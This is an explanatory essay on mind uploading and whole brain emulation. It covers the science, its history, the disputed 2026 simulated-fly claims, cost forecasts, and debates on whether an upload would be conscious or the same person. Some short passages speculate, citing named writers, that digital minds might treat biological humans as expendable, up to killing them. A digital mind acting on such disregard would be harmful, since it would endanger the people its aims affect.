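# Uploaded minds as a route to autonomy and immortality, and whether they would treat biological humans as expendable

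## What uploading is, who argued for it and how far the technology has come

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for moving a person from a brain into a computer. Technicians would record the structure of one particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the record, and run the model. If the model were good enough, it would think and act as that person would. "Upload" can mean either the running model or the act of making one. Scientists usually prefer the term "whole brain emulation" for the technical project of modelling an entire brain from its small parts and their connections, so that the model behaves as the brain did. No one has uploaded a human, a mouse or any other mammal.

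Interest in uploading comes largely from two claims about what would follow if it worked. The first is that uploads could be free and nearly immortal. A running program has no body to age, and its owner can move it to another machine or restore it from a stored copy. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes people backing up their minds, so that someone who lost an artificial brain and body in an accident could start again from the latest copy. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) calls brain preservation followed by uploading a cure for death.

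The second claim is that uploads might treat biological humans, people who still live in a human body and brain, as expendable. This means that their deaths, or the loss of everything they own, would matter too little to stop someone else's plans. The claim has mild and severe versions. Hanson expected uploads to push many ordinary workers out of their jobs, but he argued that total wealth would grow and everyone could gain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing at about the same time, expected minds without bodies to become so unlike people that human affairs would hardly concern them. The most severe versions end with the killing of everyone who stayed biological.

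Both claims depend on a procedure that works on a particular person. This would take much more than a computer model of a brain, and most of what laboratories have achieved so far is closer to brain modelling than to uploading a person.

### How the procedure would work

Hanson imagined that scientists would learn to describe the brain's small units (synapses, single cells or clusters of cells) well before they understood how those units produce intelligence. Copying a person would then start with a dead or deeply preserved brain. Laboratories that map animal brains today fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph every section under an electron microscope. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, describes this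 stage as inherently destructive. Hanson accepted this, and thought some people would volunteer even if the process destroyed their old brains.

Software then aligns the photographs and traces each neuron from section to section. It typically errs by splitting one neuron into fragments or fusing two into one, and human proofreaders find and repair these mistakes. The finished wiring diagram, which shows every neuron and every synapse between them, is called a connectome.

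A connectome is static, so the modellers must add a rule for how each unit changes over time. The simplest rule in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + I(t)$$

Here V is the cell's voltage, V_rest is the level to which it drifts back, τ sets how fast it drifts, and I(t) is the combined input from all the signals arriving at that moment. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a signal to every neuron downstream, and V drops back to a low value. More detailed models divide each cell into compartments and follow the ion channels in its membrane. The best source of values for the constants in these equations is a recording of the living neuron, which researchers have to make before they slice the brain.

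A computer then applies the rule to all the units at once, repeatedly, in small time steps. The model also needs senses and a body. Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He expected the same of early, failed uploads that got some detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. Crude eyes, ears and fingers might be enough for an upload who wrote novels or did mathematics. Better robot bodies or virtual worlds would let uploads do most other work.

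He compared this to porting software, which means moving a program to a type of machine it was not written for. A programmer can port a program without understanding what it does, provided she understands the language it was written in. Here the person is the program, and the behaviour of cells and synapses is the language. The idea is attractive because copying a person would not require a theory of memory, humour or reasoning.

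The comparison also shows that the procedure could fail if the porter doesn't know the language. Hanson thought the language could be learned because physics and biochemistry act locally and finitely and brain states survive small disturbances, so some "good enough" description of each unit ought to exist. He conceded that it might be hard to find. Thirty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list as open which details the description must include. Direct electrical junctions between neurons, particular proteins, non-neuronal cells called glia, and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) may or may not matter. Even a perfect port would not settle whether the result feels anything or is the same person.

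Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which matters for judging any claim of success. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means available, while an emulation does so by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But the diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so the model would most likely invent something plausible if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

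### The extropians and the singularitarians

People speculated about copying minds into machines before the personal computer existed, but a movement formed around the idea only in the late 1980s. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described a robot surgeon who replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a running simulation, until the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running in the machine. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who helped invent public-key cryptography, worked out what it would take for a machine to analyse the connections of a whole human brain. He later argued that cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later, might preserve enough of the brain to recover the person.

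The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988, coining the title as an opposite to entropy. Extropians wanted people to remake themselves with technology, live indefinitely and trade freely, and most distrusted governments. Much of the early argument about uploads took place on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. An Extropy Institute followed soon after and lasted until 2006. Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, published his upload article in *Extropy* in 1994. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, was a prolific contributor to the list. In 2008, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, working at Oxford, wrote a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions of simulation and emulation from that roadmap and measure progress from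 2008.

Many singularitarians were also extropians, but their aim was narrower. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would bring a "singularity", a change beyond which ordinary forecasting fails. A singularitarian expects this and works to bring it about or to make it go well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined the Extropians list as a teenager, set out the position in *The Singularitarian Principles* and in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He saw uploading as one of several possible routes to greater intelligence. Hanson's scenario, by contrast, depended on uploads arriving before human-level artificial intelligence.

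### What neuroscientists have mapped and recorded

The 2008 roadmap divided a distant goal into parts that laboratories could measure. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives neuron counts for five species to show the size of the task. The table lists those counts alongside the mapping and recording results from the survey's full text.

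| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Best recording of single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half the neurons, for minutes |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain photographed, proofreading unfinished | about 80% of the brain, at roughly one reading a second |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete female brain, complete male central nervous system | tens of thousands of neurons |
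| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | about one million neurons, all in the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | tiny volumes, in patients under treatment |

The human sample is less complete than the table makes it look. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, of which proofreaders have fully checked 104.

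Brain mapping has advanced faster than the recording of brain activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect the gap to last. A laboratory can preserve dead tissue and spend years photographing it, but recording requires a living brain, preferably in an animal that is behaving naturally. The most productive recording method, calcium imaging, uses a protein that glows when a neuron is active. It covers many cells but usually takes only 1 to 30 readings a second, too slow to separate individual spikes in many types of neuron. Electrodes detect every spike, but only from a few hundred or a few thousand neurons near the probe. No one has yet recorded 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once, and the physical obstacles to doing so in a whole mammalian brain are severe.

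To emulate a mammal's brain, researchers would have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their shape, their wiring and the molecules they contain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no one has solved this problem. They propose learning how to make the inference in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity in the same animal, and then applying the method to larger brains. No one yet knows whether it will work for a human cortex.

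### Why fast computers have not been enough

Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle to uploading, judging by figures in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the survey's project lead. A single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The worm has 300 neurons, and its first wiring diagram came out in 1986, so if hardware were the main problem, someone would have built a convincing simulation of it decades ago.

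The data needed to set the constants did not exist, and most of it still does not. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began around 2011, had measurements for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels and borrowed the rest from other species. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail and moves a simulated body in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical, but does little else. Another group in 2024 pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict the next stretch of activity. The predictions held for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. If the trend continued, the group would need recordings from some 8,400 worms to reach 180 steps, or about two minutes.

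Research on the worm also provides direct evidence that wiring alone does not determine how neurons affect each other. In 2023 a team stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often did not follow the anatomical map, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside the synapses. Wiring also varies between individuals, and 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. It is unclear how much these differences affect behaviour, but an upload of a particular person would have to preserve the ones that do.

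In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. It was more a test of computers than a model of anyone's mind, because almost none of its connections were right. The team extrapolated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the true number.

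Uploading would still require a lot of hardware. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 current graphics processors, which would spend most of their time moving data. Photographs of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about 1.4 zettabytes (1.4 billion terabytes) at one byte per image point, and twice that at two. These are large but familiar engineering problems. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of data as the more fundamental limit, especially the shortage of datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same individual. The best example so far comes from a zebrafish larva. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then preserved and scanned its brain.

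### The simulated fly of 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and begins to eat, while a brain made of coloured dots flickers beside it. News reports such as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the company's claim that it had emulated a complete brain in a virtual body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

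The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. The team explains that it joined several existing models. The main brain model came from work Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, and has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. (Shiu is on the Eon team, owns shares in the company, and co-wrote the 2025 survey with four others.) The body came from NeuroMechFly, an academic simulation of a fly with 87 joints.

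The brain model and the virtual body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons in the brain model. Activity spreads through the network for 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads a handful of "descending" neurons, which carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Two of them steer, one sets forward speed, others trigger grooming, and a motor neuron represents feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, turn these few signals into leg movements. The body moves, its surroundings change, and the loop starts again.

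A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon Systems also concedes that its staff chose the mappings between brain and body by hand and somewhat arbitrarily. It says the model's visual activity has little effect on what the simulated fly does, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

Critics focused on the controllers. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the body could already walk and groom, so any signal that triggered the right routine at the right moment would have looked fly-like. A three-line script would be enough: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the same objection, using the example of a random number generator in place of the brain. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation research, would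 judge an emulation by whether its internal activity matches that of a living fly, including when the fly is idle.

This objection is right about the video. It does not touch the brain model underneath, which had some independent support before Eon used it. When Shiu's team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity reached the neurons that control feeding, and the pattern matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. So the wiring of a fly does hold a good deal of information about what the fly does. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little else went into the model. Every neuron received identical properties, and the strength of each connection followed from a single formula:

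$$w_{ij} = g \, A_{ij}$$

A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if neuron j inhibits its targets. The team used a single constant, g, for the entire brain and found its value by trial and error. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was kept silent during the feeding test so that it would not interfere.

A count of synapses leaves out how much current each one passes, how long the signal takes, and how the receiving cell responds. The neuroscientists' main objection is that many different sets of these properties fit the same wiring diagram and would produce flies that behave differently, so the diagram alone does not determine behaviour. Eon Systems concedes that its work does not prove that structure alone is sufficient. The fly is also a favourable case. Mineault notes that fly brains closely resemble one another and that their wiring drives their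 function, while in the mammalian cortex much depends on learning. An upload would have to preserve what a person has learned.

Andregg answered that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replied that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as was every other brain model that used anatomical data. Some of Eon's own advisers were also unhappy. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and had advised Eon privately, said he had warned the company against claiming an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment.

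A second wave of fly videos followed within months. Researchers at the Janelia campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, with help from Google, released a map of a male fly's central nervous system, which Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts at more than 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists soon had it "playing" Doom and other video games. The map is an advance because it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's fly lacked. The games are much weaker evidence of progress. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one had trained it so heavily on a single piece of music that it failed on others. In September 2026 Mineault still held that no one had uploaded a fly.

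### Costs and dates

Mapping a whole human brain is also far from affordable. The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs roughly $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a cost of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. At the current zebrafish rate, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron has fallen by a factor of about 165 in four decades, and it would have to fall by a further factor of 10,000 to meet the human target. These figures understate the gap, because mammalian neurons are larger and more branched. Proofreading a mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

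Schons nonetheless thinks prices will fall quickly, for three reasons. Laboratories can now swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets them trace the wiring with ordinary light microscopes. E11 Bio, a non-profit, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbouring cells easier to tell apart. And Google's PATHFINDER software cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Schons thinks these tools could produce a complete map of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though no one has yet used them on an entire mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a map would take up to 17 years, with $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone. MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years.

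An emulation requires more than a wiring map. Schons expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s, at tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The human budget also looks optimistic, because he extrapolates from today's equipment prices that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion. He doubts that artificial intelligence will shorten the schedule much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry limits their speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

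None of these dates is for uploading a specific person, which is what Hanson and Hayworth had in mind. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, a working human brain without any particular person's memories, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many people to fill the gaps in each person's data. He gives no date for copying a specific person.

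## Whether the uploaded person would be conscious and the same person

Even if a laboratory copies a person and the copy talks, remembers and makes decisions exactly as she did, she may not have survived. Uploading makes her immortal only if the copy is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, and is her rather than a new person who resembles her. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats these as separate questions, because a yes to one leaves the other open. A conscious upload could be a new person with her memories, and an upload without experiences could continue her work and friendships for centuries without her getting anything out of it.

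### Whether an upload would have experiences

No instrument detects consciousness. Chalmers points out that a complete physical description of a mouse would not seem to tell anyone what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything at all. Philosophers therefore rely on general theories of consciousness when they argue about uploads. Biological theorists think consciousness is essentially biological, so no computer could have it. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so silicon parts with the right causal relations would support it as well as neurons do.

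Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He says that nobody knows how a computer could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons produce it either, and he sees no principled difference that would favour neurons. This shows only that experience is as hard to explain in neurons as in computers. His main argument for functionalism is a thought experiment about replacing a brain piece by piece.

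Imagine surgeons with a supply of tiny devices, each of which responds to every input exactly as one of the patient's neurons does. (If other cells or chemicals matter, the devices duplicate their effects too.) The surgeons swap neurons for devices one at a time. Each device affects its neighbours just as the old neuron did, so the patient goes on behaving as she would have without the operation. At the end her brain contains no neurons, and she still says that she is conscious. Chalmers sees three things that could have happened to her experience along the way:

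1. It vanished all at once, when the surgeons replaced some particular component. But they could have replaced that component in ten smaller steps. Her experience would then either fade over the ten steps or vanish at one of them, and they could divide that step again. In the end, either her experience fades or a single neuron (perhaps a piece of one) switches off an entire mind, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.
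2. It faded. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white, or hear but not see. Yet she would praise the colours of a sunset as warmly as ever and believe that nothing had changed. She would be conscious, and badly wrong about what she was experiencing.
3. It stayed the same throughout. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", meaning that any two systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states. He thinks a simulation of a conscious system would be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer, although a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

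A biological theorist can accept that the patient's experience fades without finding this strange. The surgeons chose devices that send the same signals as her neurons, and those signals control her mouth, so she will praise the sunset whether or not she sees any colour in it. Her beliefs will also stay the same, in so far as a belief is a state that makes her say and do certain things. If living tissue produces experience, replacing it should damage her experience but leave her reports intact, which is the outcome Chalmers finds hard to believe. It seems incredible because sincere reports and experience go together in every familiar case, but all of those cases involve a living brain. Chalmers concedes that it is logically possible for gradual replacement to turn everyone into zombies, beings that act like people but experience nothing.

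This reply implies that someone's thoughts about her experience can be completely disconnected from the experience itself, and a biological theorist who accepts this has to explain why he trusts his own thoughts about his experience. So the argument gives a real reason to favour functionalism. But performing the operation would not confirm functionalism, because the patient would say the same things whichever theory was true. Chalmers expects most people to stop doubting once their friends and relatives have had partial replacements and behave normally. He is probably right, but people would stop doubting even if the biological theorists were correct.

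Others question the assumptions behind uploading. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, notes that brain emulation assumes a brain has finitely many relevant features, which no one has established. He adds that whether a system is conscious, or what kind of consciousness it has, could depend on its physical material as well as its organisation. *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* makes the milder claim that human consciousness requires a human body and a human social life. On that view, a brain pattern running in a machine might have some sort of consciousness, but not a recognisably human one. Chalmers allows his upload artificial eyes, ears and limbs, which partly answers this objection.

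Chalmers's argument also covers only perfect replacements. Existing brain models all simplify real neurons to some degree, and early uploads would presumably be approximations as well. The thought experiment doesn't show how inaccurate an upload could be and still be conscious.

### The pattern view and Olson's objection

Even if functionalists are right and the upload is conscious, it may still be a different person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and therefore has the same organisation and conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

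Most transhumanists would answer with the pattern view of identity, which holds that a person survives if the organisation of her mind continues, whatever material carries it. Hans Moravec (1986) named the view in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, where he wrote, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved." He contrasted it with "body identity", the assumption that a person is the stuff of a particular body.

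Moravec's imagined robot surgeon, who reappeared two years later in *Mind Children*, makes the view attractive. The surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that models them, and runs it on a computer beside her. It then fits tiny relays around the clump and gives her a button that switches between tissue and program. She switches back and forth, and if she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. She never loses her train of thought. Joe Strout's *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (1994) called this a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind".

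The button proves less than it appears to, because a program that sends the same signals as the clump will leave the patient reporting no difference, whatever has happened to her. Moravec did not think the surgery was essential. He also proposed an instant scan, and a portable computer that would watch its owner for decades, learn to imitate her and take over her life when she died. The imitator is a doubtful case for the pattern view, because it would match her behaviour without necessarily reproducing what went on in her brain. Zanichelli and colleagues would therefore class it as a simulation, not an emulation.

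Moravec had a practical motive for uploading, since he expected machines to overtake people and wanted to join them. In Moravec (1989), *After Life*, he complained that long life would lose much of its point if humans spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He was willing to let the self change a great deal. Uploads would trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences, and the idea of "you" would become fuzzy. Someone afraid of death may not be hoping for this kind of immortality. Chalmers is more optimistic about radical enhancement, provided that it happens one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last.

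Mike Perry (2000), in *Forever for All*, went further than Moravec. He held that a survivor must have authentic memories of the earlier person and identify with her, but needs no physical or psychological continuity with her. A replica built long after someone's death could then be that person, alive again. Other extropians rejected copying altogether. In a 2001 exchange on the Extropians list, Harvey Newstrom complained that people kept turning up to insist that a copy was an acceptable way to upload, and that the list had no consensus on the question. Leitl (2001), in *Re: uploading and the survival hang-up*, found this disconcerting because he thought the question could be stated formally and left no room for interpretation.

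The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, thinks the pattern view fails because people are material things, and moving information does not move a material thing. No one can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, for example. A material thing can exchange all its matter over time, as living bodies do, but some of the old matter has to remain at each stage. Scanning may leave a brain unharmed or destroy it, but either way the brain does not move to the computer or become it. If people are organisms or brains, the same is true of them.

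A defender of uploading could reply that a person is a pattern and not a material thing. Olson asks what sort of thing a pattern is. It is most naturally understood as something many objects can share, as all copies of *Moby-Dick* share a sequence of words. But a sequence of words doesn't do anything and can't change while remaining the same sequence, whereas people fall asleep, wake up and change their minds. The object that has the pattern is the thing that changes, and that object is again the organism.

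Moravec's own example has this weakness. He typed the message "I am not jelly" and observed that it was still one message after thousands of printed copies. He then had to add that a mind is a process as well as a pattern, and that two running copies soon diverge into different people, which copies of a message do not do. A supporter of uploading could give up the claim that people are patterns and say only that a person continues when her memories and character continue. This psychological theory of identity is a respectable position in philosophy. Olson says that anyone who takes it is merely asserting that people can survive without any of their old matter. He has a point, although his own requirement also rests largely on intuitions about ordinary objects, and someone who values her mind far more than her brain may not share them.

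### The surviving original and the two copies

The psychological theory has a problem when more than one person continues the original's memories and character. Chalmers describes a man called Dave whose brain survives the scan, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is someone else. If the scan had destroyed the brain, everything inside the computer would be the same. It is hard to see why DigiDave would be Dave in this case if he was not before, so it follows that destructive scanning kills Dave.

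Two uploads of the same person create a problem in logic. Call the original person P and the uploads U₁ and U₂. Both have the same claim to be P, but they cannot both be P, because

$$U_1 = P \ \text{ and } \ U_2 = P \ \text{ together imply } \ U_1 = U_2.$$

The uploads run on separate machines, and one can be bored while the other is amused, so they are two people. Philosophers call such cases branching or fission. Many psychological theorists respond that a person survives as her psychological successor only if she has just one. Olson finds this condition arbitrary, since nothing in the second computer affects the first. It would also mean that a painless scan that left the brain intact would kill the patient, because she would then have two successors. Martians could even end someone's existence by scanning his brain from a distance, without anyone noticing.

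A closest-continuer theory avoids that result by holding that a person survives as whichever successor has the closest relation to her. Dave is therefore BioDave if BioDave exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. A drawback is that Dave's survival in the computer then depends on what happens to a body elsewhere. Moravec treated survival as a matter of degree. He thought that if someone makes two copies and destroys one instantly, no one has died, because everything the destroyed copy might have done remains possible. Once the copies have lived apart for a year, he thought, destroying either is murder. By the same reasoning, he regarded a recent backup as most of a person.

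Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of this debate, proposed that identity may not be what matters. He considered a person whose two brain hemispheres are put into separate bodies, where both function well. Neither of the resulting people can be identical to the original, but each has the connections of memory, intention and character that make ordinary survival worth having, and having two such successors instead of one would not be a disaster. Parfit called these connections relation R and argued that people should care about R, whether or not strict identity comes with it. On this view, someone who is uploaded while the original survives need not settle which successor is really him, because he has what matters in both. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best answer to such cases, though he admits that it doesn't settle which successor would own the original's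 house.

Olson tests Parfit's idea by imagining that kidnappers will scan his brain without harming it and create a computer person psychologically just like him. They will then torture one of the two, and he may choose which. If relation R is all that matters, he should be indifferent. He says he would far rather they tortured the computer person, even if he were completely selfish, and he doubts that he is unusual. Moravec attributed a similar reaction, the fear of death in people who have a backup, to instincts that evolved when each person had only one body. That may be right, but anyone can dismiss an inconvenient intuition this way, including the intuitions that favour uploading. Olson isn't very confident of the result, and says he may be wrong about what is in his own interest.

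Kent raises the possibility that the question has an answer no one can yet see. Before modern genetics, it might have been reasonable to say that a child's father was simply the man who acted as one and whom others treated as one. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact about fatherhood, which now matters to many people and in many legal systems. A future science of consciousness might likewise reveal a further fact about personal identity, for example that a person can have only one true successor even when several are functionally identical. Kent does not predict this, but anyone who chooses destructive uploading because of Parfit's argument takes the risk that it will happen.

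### Whether gradual replacement is safer than scan-and-copy

People who distrust copying often make an exception for Moravec's surgery and similar procedures, and Chalmers gives an argument for doing so. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that changing 1 percent of a brain turns it into someone else's, and if no single month ends Dave's life, he is still there after the hundredth. Ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and few people think this slowly kills them, which weakens the objection that survival comes in degrees and Dave dies a little every month. Chalmers adds that if Dave stays awake throughout, a single stream of consciousness runs from the first month to the last, which he considers an extremely strong reason to say that Dave survived.

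Chalmers then speeds up the operation. If Dave survives replacement over years, he should survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. The limit is a procedure that replaces the whole brain at once, and Chalmers finds it hard to say why this should be fatal when a procedure lasting a few seconds is not. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter, as they seem to for a ship. A ship whose owner replaces every plank over the years is arguably the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers would happily undergo gradual uploading but would hesitate to undergo the destructive kind.

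In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that it is inconsistent to prefer gradual replacement. They assume both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then imagine an intermediate procedure in which artificial neurons settle beside all the biological ones, learn their behaviour, and take over all at once when a switch is flipped.

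This instant replacement seems to differ from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. The philosophers Corabi and Schneider objected that an uploaded person would have to jump from brain to computer without crossing the space between. Wiley and Koene answer that every replacement involves such a jump, because an artificial neuron can't occupy the same spot as the biological one. Each gap is about 10 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and over a whole brain the gaps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. If people can survive those jumps, Wiley and Koene see no reason why a jump of a few metres across an operating theatre should kill them.

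Instant replacement differs from slow replacement only in speed, and even finishing in 100 days would require replacing 10,000 neurons every second without a break. Wiley and Koene ask at what rate survival would become death. A sharp limit seems absurd, and if survival instead declined gradually with speed, two brains identical in every atom would contain different proportions of the original person because they were replaced at different rates. A critic might say that they are exploiting vague boundaries, as in the old puzzle where removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. They reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, but whether instant and slow replacement differ in preserving the person is the point in dispute. They prefer the simpler theory, in which neither speed nor distance affects identity.

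Wiley and Koene's argument works well against anyone who thinks speed or distance matters in itself. It is weaker against Olson, who denies that identical products must have the same identity. A replica of the Rosetta Stone could match the original atom for atom, but it would be new, and the original dates from the second century BC. Olson's rule about matter also provides the dividing line that Wiley and Koene say is missing. If surgeons replace a brain in steps, some of the old parts remain until the last step, whereas none remain if they replace it all at once. A person might therefore survive a fast replacement in steps and die in a simultaneous one. Olson's principle allows this conclusion, though he does not draw it and doubts that anyone believes only the gradual method could work.

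Wiley and Koene also acknowledge that someone convinced that a copy is only a copy could accept every step of the argument and conclude that gradual replacement is fatal too. They urge the optimistic reading and think that a mind can split into several descendants with equal claims to the original's identity. Both have ties to organisations that promote brain preservation or emulation. The dispute matters somewhat in practice for people alive now, because the methods that laboratories are developing involve slicing a dead brain, and nobody has a device that could replace a working neuron, which gradual uploading would require.

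### What people who preserve brains expect

The people most likely to stake their own survival on the answer tend to be optimistic. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), including *Extropy* co-founder Max More, surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of humans by cold or chemicals in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 46 people invited between April and June 2025, 22 replied. One question asked what respondents thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was carried out optimally. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves were asked to answer as they imagined a particular person who had signed up would.

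Thirteen of the 22 (59 percent) mostly or fully expected emulation to be revival and to allow continuity of experience. Three more (14 percent) leaned that way, one (5 percent) was unsure, and one leaned against. Four (18 percent) mostly or fully expected it not to be revival.

This is weak evidence about identity. McKenzie and colleagues found their respondents through their professional networks and among the speakers at a biostasis conference, and they say that people who choose this field are likely to be optimistic about it. Several respondents run or work for preservation organisations. With only 22 answers, each person counts for almost five percentage points.

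Philosophers are much more divided, although these surveys asked them about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent death. By 2020, 40 percent favoured death and 35 percent survival, according to figures that McKenzie and colleagues quote. The 2009 answers depended heavily on the respondent's theory of identity, with 67 percent of those who held a psychological view choosing survival and 70 percent of those who held a biological view choosing death. Even among cryonicists, only about half thought that an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter, according to another survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite.

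### If the upload is someone else, or no one

These doubts weaken the promise of immortality far more than they weaken the warning that uploads might treat humans as expendable. An upload that matches its original's behaviour can earn money, hire staff, write software or command weapons whether or not it is conscious or the same person. If Olson is right, the upload of a dead company founder is a new person who seems to remember building the company and may want it back. If the founder is still alive, the two could go to court over the shares, since both would have memories of earning them.

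John Filiss's *Uploading*, a sceptical essay on the extropian literature, warns that uploading might be "the most perfect (if unintentional) method of wiping out the human race", because it destroys each individual and replaces him with a reasonable facsimile. On the pattern view nobody would have died, so the warning holds only if that view is false. The danger doesn't require hostile uploads, only a steady supply of volunteers. The uploads would probably encourage them, since, as one respondent in the biostasis survey remarked, a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving by emulation would remain enthusiastic about it.

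## How digital form could extend life and independence, and what could take them away

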